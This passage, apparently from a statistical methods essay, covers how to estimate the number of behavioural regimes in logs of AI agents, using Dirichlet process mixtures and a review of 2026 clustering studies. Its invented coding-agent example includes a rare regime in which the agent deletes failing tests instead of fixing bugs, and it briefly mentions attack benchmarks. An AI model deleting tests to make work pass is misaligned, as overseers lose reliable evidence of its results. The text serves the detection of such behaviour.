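The distribution of the labels is more stable than their number. Rivers appear in 80.5% of all responses and 85.1% of those with a single metaphor, while no other comparison exceeds 18.4% of the first group or 5.2% of the second. This contradicts the description of two main clusters but confirms that the responses are heavily concentrated. A new instance of Claude, which saw only the text, chose a main comparison that matched one of the original labels in all 100 responses it checked. That shows the labels are repeatable, although both readers were the same model and there is no independent standard for how finely to divide the comparisons, so a reader could reasonably count a tide as a kind of river.

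### From controlled prompts to ordinary use

Repeated sampling solves some of the problems of behaviour logs. If the model and prompt are fixed and each conversation starts afresh, the responses are exchangeable. If a recognisable behaviour appears in none of 1,000 responses, we can be 95% confident that its probability under that prompt is below about 0.3%. Researchers can also vary the prompt to find out what causes a behaviour.

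Controlled prompts can also reveal regimes that a model has but rarely shows. Cui and colleagues found that the model usually concentrated on one strategy for a given problem. When every initial attempt had failed, instructing it to use the best alternative strategy solved more problems than the same number of further attempts without an instruction. They chose the best alternative by its success rate, which biases the comparison in its favour. Even so, the successes show that the model could solve problems it had seemed unable to solve, an ability that a log of its unprompted solutions could have missed.

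Sampling 50 responses from each model is a sensible experimental design, but it can't establish how often each regime occurs in ordinary use, because that depends on what people ask and which model they use. For example, only five of the 15 models produced lists of metaphors. One model gave a list in 86% of its responses, while the five OpenAI models never did.

Small changes in wording also matter. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective number of directions in which the embeddings varied rose from 43.7 to 120.2, averaged over the topics. The effective number of labelled ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The reader also failed to classify many more of the responses, so the true change in ideas is uncertain. An analyst who sampled with only one of these wordings could be misled about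 what users see.

The experiments also do not cover agents. Harrasse and colleagues explicitly make no claim about tool use or long-horizon planning, where each action changes what the model sees next. A coding agent may loop only after a particular edit and failed test, and repeated sampling from the opening prompt would miss this unless each run continued long enough to reach that point.

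## Clusters in the logs of AI agents

Several studies published in 2026 sorted the runs of AI agents, or the failures of language models, into types. None used a Dirichlet process mixture, but they show how much the number of types can depend on the analyst and the tasks.

### Five types among 126 configurations

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* covers 64,380 attempts by 126 configurations to fix software bugs. Each pairs a language model with a framework, the software that supplies its tools and workflow. The researchers summarised each configuration by 16 features, such as the share of exploration and the rate of repeated actions. They reduced these to three dimensions and grouped the configurations with k-means, which requires choosing the number of clusters in advance.

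The silhouette score was 0.40 for four clusters, 0.32 for five and 0.29 for six. The researchers chose five because the four-cluster solution merged agents that locate the fault before editing with agents that alternate edits and tests, and they thought practitioners would want to tell these apart. The six-cluster solution split off a group of only three configurations. They call four's advantage over five marginal, although the score drops more than twice as much from four to five as from five to six. Their main results don't use the clusters, so the choice matters little to the paper. But they chose five for its usefulness to practitioners, so quoting it as a finding about agents would be misleading.

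We also can't infer from the five types how many regimes one policy has, because each configuration is represented by a single point based on its typical run. The coding agent with three regimes would probably be classed as a planner, and its loops would not show up in the clusters.

### A threshold instead of a number

Some clustering methods don't require the number of clusters as an input but need a threshold that largely determines it. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one policy in each of five simulated environments. For each policy, they trained a "challenger" on records of the policy's safety tests and searched for starting positions from which the challenger earned more reward. They then clustered the original policy's episodes from those positions.

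The clustering was hierarchical, with distance measured by dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences in time to align them. Merging stops at a threshold that the analyst sets as a fraction of the largest merge distance. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Environment | Episodes found | Clusters at 0.10 | Clusters at 0.20 | Clusters at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 106 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
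| MountainCar | 3,752 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Acrobot | 5,450 | 279 | 131 | 55 |
| Hopper | 1,739 | 1,030 | 94 | 57 |
| Walker2D | 1,543 | 1,506 | 1,111 | 445 |

At the strictest threshold, nearly every Walker2D episode is its own "behavioural pattern". Even at the loosest, a pattern contains about 3.5 episodes on average. He and colleagues relate the high number of patterns to the number of dimensions in the environment. Continuous variation seems a more likely explanation than hundreds of distinct ways of walking. The policy and the simulator are both deterministic, so each starting position gives one episode, and small differences at the start can grow over as many as 1,000 steps.

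The MountainCar result is much better evidence of distinct groups, because the count barely changes when the threshold triples. But the count covers only the episodes in which the challenger did better, not everything the policy does.

Another weakness of a relative threshold is that adding one extremely unusual episode to the log could lower the number of clusters. Such an episode can raise the largest merge distance, which also raises the distance at which merging stops.

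### Reruns and weights

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) clustered 1,253 test questions by which of 18 language models failed them. It represented each question by a vector of the models' passes and failures, joined to an embedding of the question's text. The published analysis gives 25 clusters, but a rerun gave 23, even though every random step used a fixed seed. Saban attributes the difference to the clustering algorithm's sensitivity to seeding.

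The weight on the text matters more. At six increasing weights from 0 to 1, the number of clusters is 16, 25, 14, 12, 8 and 15. Saban reports choosing the weight by silhouette score, but the chosen weight of 0.1 has a score of 0.12, while a weight of 0.3 has a score of 0.28 and gives 14 clusters. The chosen weight leaves fewer questions unclustered, 3% against 24%. Its total of 25 clusters partly results from a rule that splits any cluster with more than 200 questions, which divided one cluster of 278.

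A shuffling test supports the view that the results have some structure. Saban shuffled each model's results across the questions 1,000 times, and the silhouette score never reached its original value. However, the test kept the cluster labels from the real data, which tends to lower the scores of shuffled data. The test is good evidence that the models' failures are related, but a solution with 14 clusters might pass it too.

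These clusters correspond to kinds of question, but the same method, applied to 630 recordings of attacks on agents, produced a cluster that reflected a faulty measurement. A language model acting as judge gave attack success rates that differed from the real ones by 73 to 100 percentage points. An analyst who clusters logs by automatic labels may therefore find a regime in the labeller's behaviour rather than the agent's.

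### Cluster counts as a measure of diversity

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for questions a language model gets wrong and groups the failures by density. Across 12 models, the number of clusters had a correlation of 0.864 with the error rate. Huang and colleagues conclude that models with more errors fail in more diverse ways, and that the number of clusters is a meaningful signal of that diversity.

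There is a simpler explanation, which is that more failures produce more clusters. Multiplying the published number of clusters by their average size gives the number of clustered failures for four of the models:

| Model | Clustered failures | Clusters | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 108 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 149 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral-14b | 191 | 18 | 10.6 |
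| Llama-3.1-8b | 239 | 19 | 12.6 |

The number of clusters rises with the number of failures, while the clusters stay about the same size. An analyst could separate the two explanations by sampling the same number of failures from each model and clustering those.

The number of failures isn't the whole explanation, though. Failures on existing benchmarks gave only four clusters for Llama-3.1-8b, with about 241 clustered failures. This fits the claim that the search finds finer distinctions, but the search may also create some of them, because part of it generates close variants of promising questions, which would naturally form dense groups. In the five models for which the paper gives a figure, between 32% and 51% of the failures stayed outside every cluster, so a count of clusters leaves out whatever variety those failures contain.

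### Kinds of task and kinds of framework

Even a stable cluster may reflect a kind of task rather than a behavioural regime. A coding agent whose only rule is to read until it finds the fault will read a lot on large code bases and very little on one-line fixes, so a log of these two kinds of bug will give two clusters. Repeated runs on the same bug help to distinguish the two cases. If ten such runs split between planning and quick editing, differences between bugs can't explain the split.

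The largest collection of agent runs among these studies shows why this matters. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, gathered 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks and analysed 27,803 of them, covering 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 kinds of task. For each of 318 features they fitted

$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{t(i)} + \beta_{h(i)} + \gamma_{m(i)} + e_i$$

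where $y_i$ is the feature's value in run $i$, $\mu$ is a constant, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the effects of the task, the harness and the model. The remainder $e_i$ varies between runs. They subtracted the estimated task and harness effects before looking for traits of the models.

The paper doesn't report the share of variance due to task or harness, but its later filters give some indication of how much the task matters. After the adjustment, 179 features were reproducible for the same model on the same kind of task. Of these, 118 also ranked models in a reasonably similar way across different kinds of task, so about a third didn't carry over. Of the 118, 79 also distinguished the models from one another well enough to keep.

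For those 79 features, differences between models explained 10% to 49% of the remaining variance; the selection rule set the 10% minimum. The other 51% to 90% was variation between runs of the same model. Some of that could come from behavioural regimes, but it also includes differences between tasks of the same kind. Zhao and colleagues summarised the features as six continuous scales, such as how consistently a model writes out a plan, and didn't test whether a single model's runs form groups.

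The labels add further uncertainty. A language model labelled the actions, and in a check of 56 steps its agreement with a human was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model labelled 22 steps as planning, while the human labelled 11. Averaging over a long run reduces random errors, but not a consistent tendency to label steps as planning when a person wouldn't.

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* measures the effect of the framework more directly, by comparing three language models, each running in six to eight frameworks. With the model fixed, the framework explained between 17% and 90% of the variance in each action feature's ranked values. Most differences between frameworks remained when the researchers compared runs on the same bugs. Pooling one model's logs from several products is therefore likely to produce clusters that correspond to the products. Within one product,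 the framework is part of the policy, so this problem doesn't arise until someone changes the framework.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, compared runs of the same model on the same task. They ran each model 50 times on each task and kept only tasks with both successful and failed runs. In one analysis, they clustered the steps within each task and represented each run as a sequence of cluster labels. They trained classifiers on about 33 of these sequences to predict whether the other runs succeeded. The probability that a classifier ranked a successful run above a failed one ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance.

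This is fairly strong evidence that one policy can take recognisably different paths through the same task, but weaker evidence for separate regimes, because a classifier can also divide a continuum in two. The steps include the environment's responses as well as the agent's actions, so part of the difference may come from error messages that appeared mainly in the failed runs.

### Changes over weeks and months

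Benchmark runs don't show how an agent changes after deployment. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed a deployed agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in 14 batches on the same nine aspects of quality, such as latency and coherence.

The raw scores stopped improving when a stricter reviewer joined. The two main reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches, and after correcting for this, Zhang and Esposito found that reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. Customers' support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% per month relative to tickets about technical issues, which supports the corrected trend. If the features used to count regimes depend on someone's judgement, a new reviewer could similarly make a regime seem to appear or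 vanish.

Reliability also changed between updates to the firm's production code. At the estimated rate of change, it takes about five weeks for the uncertainty about the agent's current reliability to grow as large as the biggest change at any update. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes. Zhang and Esposito measured quality and didn't count types of behaviour, so their study can't show whether those changes involved new regimes.

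Repeated tests of models served under the same name have found larger shifts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Such a reversal changes the proportions of known behaviours, but not necessarily the number of regimes. The paper also notes that none of the drift studies it covers gives the smallest change it can detect.

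*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports the closest case to a vanished regime. In May 2026, eight runs with GPT-4o as the evaluator showed a strong effect, averaging 1.18 on the paper's scale. In June, eight identical runs all gave exactly zero. The researchers checked that the protocol and the model's name were the same, and inferred that the provider had silently updated the model. That is plausible, but a fault in processing the responses could also produce exact zeros in every run, and this is only one case.

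None of these studies fits a Dirichlet process mixture to the log of a whole deployment, reports how the number of regimes changed over time, or compares the regimes that appear in testing with those that appear in use. The interviewing firm scored 910 recordings from pre-release tests, and clustering these with the production interviews would be one way to make that comparison.

### What the logs can miss

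Once analysts have defined the behaviours, they can use a complete log to establish which occurred, how often and when. They can establish less from a sample, which may miss rare behaviours. The interviewing agent conducted at least 32,000 interviews a week, and reviewers scored fewer than one in 250. If the 2,611 scored interviews were a random sample, a regime that occurs once in 1,000 interviews would have a 7% chance of being absent from them, even though it occurred more than 30 times a week. A regime that occurs in 1% of interviews could easily be absent from the smallest complete batch, which had 68, so its absence there is very weak evidence that it has vanished.

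Even a complete log can't show regimes that were never triggered. The MountainCar policy that He and colleagues tested succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary episodes, yet two-hour searches found an average of 167 failures. Deliberately searching for difficult situations can reveal behaviour that is rare in ordinary use, but it doesn't measure how often that behaviour occurs there.

It is harder to tell from a log why behaviour changed than when it changed. Zhang and Esposito had a dated record of the firm's code changes and still couldn't explain why reliability changed between them. Someone might have changed a setting outside the code, the provider might have updated the model without renaming it, or different people might have been applying for jobs.

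## Estimating and reporting the number in practice

An analyst can realistically estimate only the number of regimes that the policy visited in one specified log. In an invented example, a coding agent attempts 1,000 bugs ten times each, producing a log of 10,000 episodes. Unknown to the analyst, the agent plans first in 5,970 episodes, edits immediately in 3,780 and loops in 200. In another 30 it deletes the failing test instead of fixing the bug, and the remaining 20 are oddities.

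### Choices before fitting

The first choice is the unit of observation, because the prior expected number of regimes depends on the number of observations. Episodes are suitable for studying how the agent approaches a task, and steps for studying what it does within one.

With several runs per bug, the analyst can reduce task effects by subtracting each bug's average from every feature. This removes clusters that only reflect large code bases, but it can also remove a regime. If the agent loops in all ten runs on one bug, with 12 repeated failures each time, subtraction leaves zeros, just as it does for a bug on which the agent never loops. It is safer to model the differences between bugs explicitly, or to fit the mixture with and without the subtraction and read the episodes in any cluster that appears in only one of the two fits.

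The kernel has to be flexible enough to describe one regime with one component. The analyst can test this by fitting the mixture to a few hundred episodes that a reader has judged to belong to one regime. If the model keeps splitting them into several components, the kernel is too rigid, and transforming the features or using a skewed kernel may help. A kernel that can have two peaks is too flexible, because one component could cover two regimes.

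The priors on the kernel's parameters matter most for small clusters. For normal kernels, Grün and Malsiner-Walli centre the prior for the component means on the median of the data and make it about as wide as the data's range. Their prior on each covariance matrix acts like a few extra observations whose variance is 75% of that of the whole data set. These hardly affect a cluster of 5,970 episodes, but they can make a tight cluster of ten look much wider than it is.

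### Setting α from the count it implies

Suppose the analyst expects about four regimes and thinks more than seven unlikely. Setting $E[K_n] = 4$ at 10,000 episodes gives $\alpha \approx 0.32$. With this value, the prior probability is about 5% for a single cluster and 3% for more than seven. If either figure looks wrong, the analyst should change the prior before fitting. An analyst who puts a gamma prior on $\alpha$ should check the same probabilities, averaged over that prior.

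The cluster count implied by the prior also helps to interpret the result. *CliPS* fits a Dirichlet process mixture to 93 children's reactions to unfamiliar situations, using a gamma prior on $\alpha$ with mean 0.05. That prior gives a single cluster a probability of about 80%, but the posterior gave it no support. If the kernel is right, the data therefore strongly favour more than one cluster. The evidence for exactly two is weaker, because just over half of the saved partitions had more than two.

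To compare logs of different lengths, the analyst can reset $\alpha$ to keep the prior expected count the same. For an expected count of four clusters, $\alpha$ is about 0.43 at 1,000 episodes and 0.32 at 10,000. Alamichel and colleagues tried this with a ten-component finite mixture on data from three normal components. With a fixed Dirichlet parameter of 1, the posterior mean count rose from 4.9 at 20 observations to 8.7 at 20,000. When they reset the parameter to keep the prior expected count at five, the posterior appeared to stay near three. No theorem covers this rule, but it at least stops the prior alone from making the count grow with the length of the log.

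### Fitting and checking

The analyst should fit a Dirichlet process mixture and a mixture of finite mixtures with the same kernel and base measure, so that any difference in the results comes from the prior on clusters. The large clusters will probably be the same in both models, and any small clusters that differ need a closer look. For clustering steps, the main model should be a sticky HDP-HMM, with each episode treated as a separate sequence. If the number of states changes with the stickiness $\kappa$, the report should give the timescale along with the number.

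Several checks can then show how fragile the number is:

- **Seeds.** Start some runs with all episodes in one cluster and others with many clusters. Then compare their histograms of $K_n$.
- **Subsamples.** Draw whole bugs rather than single episodes, to keep related runs together.
- **Held-out prediction.** Hold out whole bugs too. A clear loss of accuracy suggests too few clusters, but equal accuracy does not rule out too many.
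- **Features or embeddings.** Repeat the analysis with a different representation of the same episodes.

The last check can change the conclusion. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) clustered benchmark prompts using either sentence embeddings or word frequencies. In one test, where the model is told to repeat a word forever, clustering with sentence embeddings cut the held-out error from about 22 to 13.8, but clustering with word frequencies cut it only to 20.7. They describe performance as relatively consistent across the two representations, which is fair for most of their tests but not for this one.

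### Planting known regimes

To test whether the method would detect a rare regime, which none of these checks does, the analyst can add one to the log. For example, the analyst could instruct the agent to rewrite whole files instead of editing lines, record episodes on many different bugs, add 30 of them to the log and refit. Repeating this with different episodes gives a detection rate. If the added episodes form their own cluster in 12 of 20 attempts, the estimated rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. At that rate, finding no other regime of that size would be weak evidence that none exists.

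Running the test with 10, 30, 100 and 300 planted episodes shows roughly how many are needed for reliable detection. The results are probably optimistic, because an agent following an instruction behaves more uniformly than one that falls into a habit. They also cover only kinds of behaviour that the analyst thought of.

The opposite test checks for false regimes. The analyst simulates logs of several lengths from a known number of regimes, with realistic skew and correlation between runs on the same bug, and counts the extra clusters. Alamichel and colleagues' simulation is a useful template because each data set contains the smaller one before it, which makes growth in the count easy to follow. However, their model used the correct kernel, and a simulation for behaviour logs should use a slightly misspecified one.

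### Corrections for small and duplicate clusters

With the convergence rate written as $\omega_n$ and the constant as $c$, the Merge-Truncate-Merge algorithm from *On posterior contraction of parameters and interpretability in Bayesian mixture modeling* has four steps:

1. Go through the components in random order, and merge any component whose parameters are within $\omega_n$ of an earlier one.
2. Set aside every component with weight at most $(c\,\omega_n)^r$, where $r$ depends on how the theory measures the distance between mixtures.
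3. Also set aside a component of weight $q$ if it is at a distance $d$ from a heavier one and $q\,d^r \le (c\,\omega_n)^r$.
4. Add the weight of each component set aside to the nearest one that remains, and count those.

In theory, any positive $c$ gives a consistent count, but in a real log the cutoff for removing a component depends heavily on $c$. For a finite mixture with surplus components, Alamichel and colleagues use $\omega_n = (\log n / n)^{1/4}$ and $r = 2$. At 10,000 episodes, $\omega_n$ is 0.174, so with $c = 1$ the algorithm removes every component with less than about 3% of the weight, or about 303 episodes, which would delete the looping regime. With $c = 0.1$, the cutoff is about three episodes.

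Alamichel and colleagues found no rule for choosing $c$. They suggest trying a range of values and looking for a plateau where the count stays constant, and collecting more data if there isn't one. This worked in their simulations with at least 2,000 observations, where the smallest component had 20% of the weight. In the invented log, if the clusters are far apart, the count is four for $c$ between about 0.15 and 0.31, three up to 0.81, and two up to 3.5. The longest plateau is at two, but a count of two omits both the loops and the deleted tests, so an analyst looking for rare regimes should report all the plateaus.

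The guarantee also requires the right kernel. If the kernel is wrong, the mixture that best approximates the data may have infinitely many components, in which case there is no finite number for the algorithm to recover.

*CliPS* instead checks whether the clusters are distinct enough to identify. It keeps only the saved partitions with the most probable number of clusters, $K$, and takes a few parameters of each cluster, such as its mean. It pools these parameters over all the kept partitions and sorts them into $K$ groups with k-means. If the clusters are distinct, the $K$ clusters of each partition fall into $K$ different groups. The *non-permutation rate* is the share of partitions where this fails, and a high rate suggests overlapping or surplus clusters.

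In one application to the wage histories of 1,000 Austrian workers, the most probable number of clusters was nine. But in nearly half of the partitions with nine clusters, one cluster contained a single worker. The non-permutation rate was 8% for nine clusters and 1.4% for eight. The paper uses eight, partly because the aim was to find a few large groups.

The test is harder for small clusters to pass, which matters when the aim is to find rare behaviour. The parameters of a regime with few episodes are uncertain, so they vary more between partitions and overlap more easily with those of other regimes. A high rate is therefore a reason to inspect the small clusters, but not enough reason to delete them.

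### Allowing for a wrong kernel

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, change what the posterior conditions on. The standard posterior assumes that the model produced exactly the observed data. The *coarsened posterior* assumes only that it produced data whose distribution is close to the observed one, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The allowed distance has an exponential prior with mean $1/\lambda$. To a good approximation, this means raising the likelihood to the power $n_{\text{eff}}/n$, where

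$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{1/n + 1/\lambda}$$

The data then count as fewer than $\lambda$ observations, however long the log is, so small misfits never add up to enough evidence for new components. Miller and Dunson simulated data from two skewed components and fitted normal ones. Under the standard posterior, the inferred number of components kept growing with the sample, while under the coarsened posterior it settled at two.

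The analyst has to choose $\lambda$. Miller and Dunson's simplest example tests whether a coin is fair, tolerating errors of about 0.02 in the observed frequency, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1/(2 \times 0.02^2) = 1{,}250$. With a true frequency of 0.51, the coarsened posterior keeps favouring a fair coin, while with 0.56 it eventually rejects one. An eight-feature mixture has no such natural scale. The analyst could instead lower $\lambda$ until the model stops splitting the hand-checked single regime, then check which planted regimes it still finds.

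Coarsening makes rare regimes harder to detect. At $\lambda = 1{,}250$, 10,000 episodes count as 1,111, the 200 loops as 22 and the 30 deleted tests as about three, so a real regime of that size may disappear along with the artefacts. A better kernel reduces the need for coarsening. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) combines coarsening with a more flexible kernel for measurements of single cells, where samples are very large and the groups rarely match a standard shape.

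### Reporting more than one clustering

A single clustering doesn't show the plausible alternatives, so Wade and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian cluster analysis*, propose reporting a *credible ball* around it. The analyst centres the ball on the reported clustering and increases its radius, measured for example by the variation of information, until it contains 95% of the posterior probability. The most distant clusterings in the ball, including those with the fewest and the most clusters, show how different the answer could be. Wade and Ghahramani found that the co-clustering matrix conveys too little of this uncertainty.

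Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Bayesian Cluster Analysis*, asks whether such a ball is also a confidence set, meaning that balls computed from repeated data sets would contain the true clustering about 95% of the time. In general they won't, because with the wrong kernel the posterior can concentrate on the wrong clustering.

A ball has one centre, so it represents two competing explanations poorly. Balocchi and Wade instead summarise the posterior with several weighted clusterings, using an algorithm much like k-means. It assigns each saved partition to the nearest of $L$ representative clusterings, replaces each representative with the clustering closest on average to its group, and repeats. Each representative's weight is the share of saved partitions in its group. If the loops are separate in 55% of partitions and merged with quick editing in the rest, two representatives can show both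 clusterings.

Both summaries can still miss a rare regime. Merging the 30 deleted-test episodes with quick editing changes the variation of information by only 0.025 bits, while splitting the planning cluster in half changes it by 0.6 bits. The representatives therefore tend to show disagreements about large clusters first.

### What to report for the invented log

Counts at several minimum sizes are more informative than one total. The table gives invented posterior medians and 90% intervals for random subsets of 100 and 300 bugs and for the whole log.

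| Clusters counted | 1,000 episodes | 3,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any size | 5 (3–7) | 7 (5–10) | 9 (7–13) |
| At least 10 episodes | 3 (2–4) | 3 (3–4) | 4 (4–5) |
| At least $\sqrt{n}$ episodes (32, 55, 100) | 2 (2–2) | 3 (2–3) | 3 (3–3) |
| At least 5% of episodes | 2 (2–2) | 2 (2–2) | 2 (2–2) |

The total number of clusters keeps growing, but the number of large clusters doesn't keep growing with it. The second row rises to four because the deleted-tests cluster exceeds ten episodes only in the full log, so a fixed minimum size can make a regime that was already present look new.

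The $\sqrt{n}$ cutoff has the same order as Ascolani's rate for surplus clusters, but without a constant, that rate is no reason to choose 100 over 20 or 500. A cutoff of 100 would also discard the 30 deleted tests, which a safety team would probably want to know about more than anything else in the table.

Clusters below the cutoff therefore need their own check. First, the same episodes should stay together, and apart from the rest, in most saved partitions under both priors and with different seeds.

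The check should also test whether the regime recurs, ideally in new data. If the 30 deletions come from nearly 30 different bugs, another 10,000 episodes on new bugs should contain about 30 more, with about a 2% chance of fewer than 20. If the deletions instead come from all ten runs on each of three bugs, the regime may depend on something unusual about those bugs. A new sample of 1,000 bugs would then have about a 5% chance of containing no such bug, so finding no deletions would be less surprising. Someone should also read the episodes, and a prompting test like the one Cui and colleagues used can add evidence.

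A short report on this log might read:

> In 10,000 episodes (ten runs on each of 1,000 bugs), we found three clusters with at least 100 episodes each. A fourth, in which the agent deletes a failing test, has 30 episodes on 27 bugs and appeared again in a new log. We also found five smaller clusters, with 20 episodes in total, but could not confirm them. The expected number of clusters under our prior was four. When we planted 20 regimes of 30 episodes each, the method recovered 12, so we may have missed others of that size.

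The report should also specify the features, the kernel, the base measure and the method of summarising the posterior.

### Using an uncertain number in later estimates

Often the number of clusters is only a step towards another estimate, such as a success rate. Fixing the number at its most probable value makes that estimate look more certain than it is. Llewellyn and colleagues avoid this in their model of benchmark prompts, where near-duplicate prompts provide less information than independent ones. Their method repeats these steps 10,000 times:

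1. Draw a number of clusters $S$ from its prior.
2. Divide the prompt embeddings into $S$ clusters by hierarchical clustering.
3. Draw one success probability for each cluster, given the results on its prompts.
4. Average these probabilities, and weight the draw by how well the $S$ clusters explain all the results.

The weighted draws give an estimate that accounts for uncertainty about $S$. One benchmark has 58 prompts that try to make a model print raw terminal control codes. For Mamba-2.8B, the ordinary estimate of the attack success rate was 0.31, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.40. With sentence embeddings, the method gave 0.26, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.28, and the held-out error fell from 45.5 to 12.2.

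The better prediction is good evidence that the clusters are useful, but the narrow interval is doubtful, because the estimate was 0.20, well outside it, when people supplied the cluster labels. Given $S$, the method also treats the clusters' membership as certain. Llewellyn and colleagues call the prior on $S$ relatively diffuse, but for 58 prompts its mean is 30 clusters and about 95% of its probability lies between 20 and 41. They did try other priors and found that the results changed only under particularly informative ones.

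An analyst of behaviour logs already has a sample of partitions, which reflects uncertainty about both the number of clusters and their membership. For a quantity $q$, the equivalent calculation averages over the $M$ saved partitions $z^{(m)}$:

$$p(q \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(q \mid x, z^{(m)})$$

The benchmark model of Llewellyn and colleagues gives every cluster equal weight, which should not carry over to logs. Equal weights make sense when the number of near-duplicate prompts is an accident of how someone built the benchmark, but in a log the frequencies are part of what the analyst wants to know. Suppose the coding agent fixes the bug in 80% of planning episodes, 60% of quick-editing episodes and none of the looping episodes. Ignoring the other 50 episodes, the success rate is about 71% when each regime is weighted by its size and 47% when all regimes are weighted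 equally. If the model needlessly splits planning in two, the equally weighted rate rises to 55% although the agent's behaviour is the same.

Averaging works only if $q$ means the same thing in every partition. The meaning of "the success rate of cluster 4" changes between partitions, because some merge that cluster with another. Once the analyst has found and named a regime, it is better to write a rule for recognising it, such as whether the agent deleted a failing test, and count the episodes that satisfy the rule. The resulting rate does not depend on how many clusters the model found.
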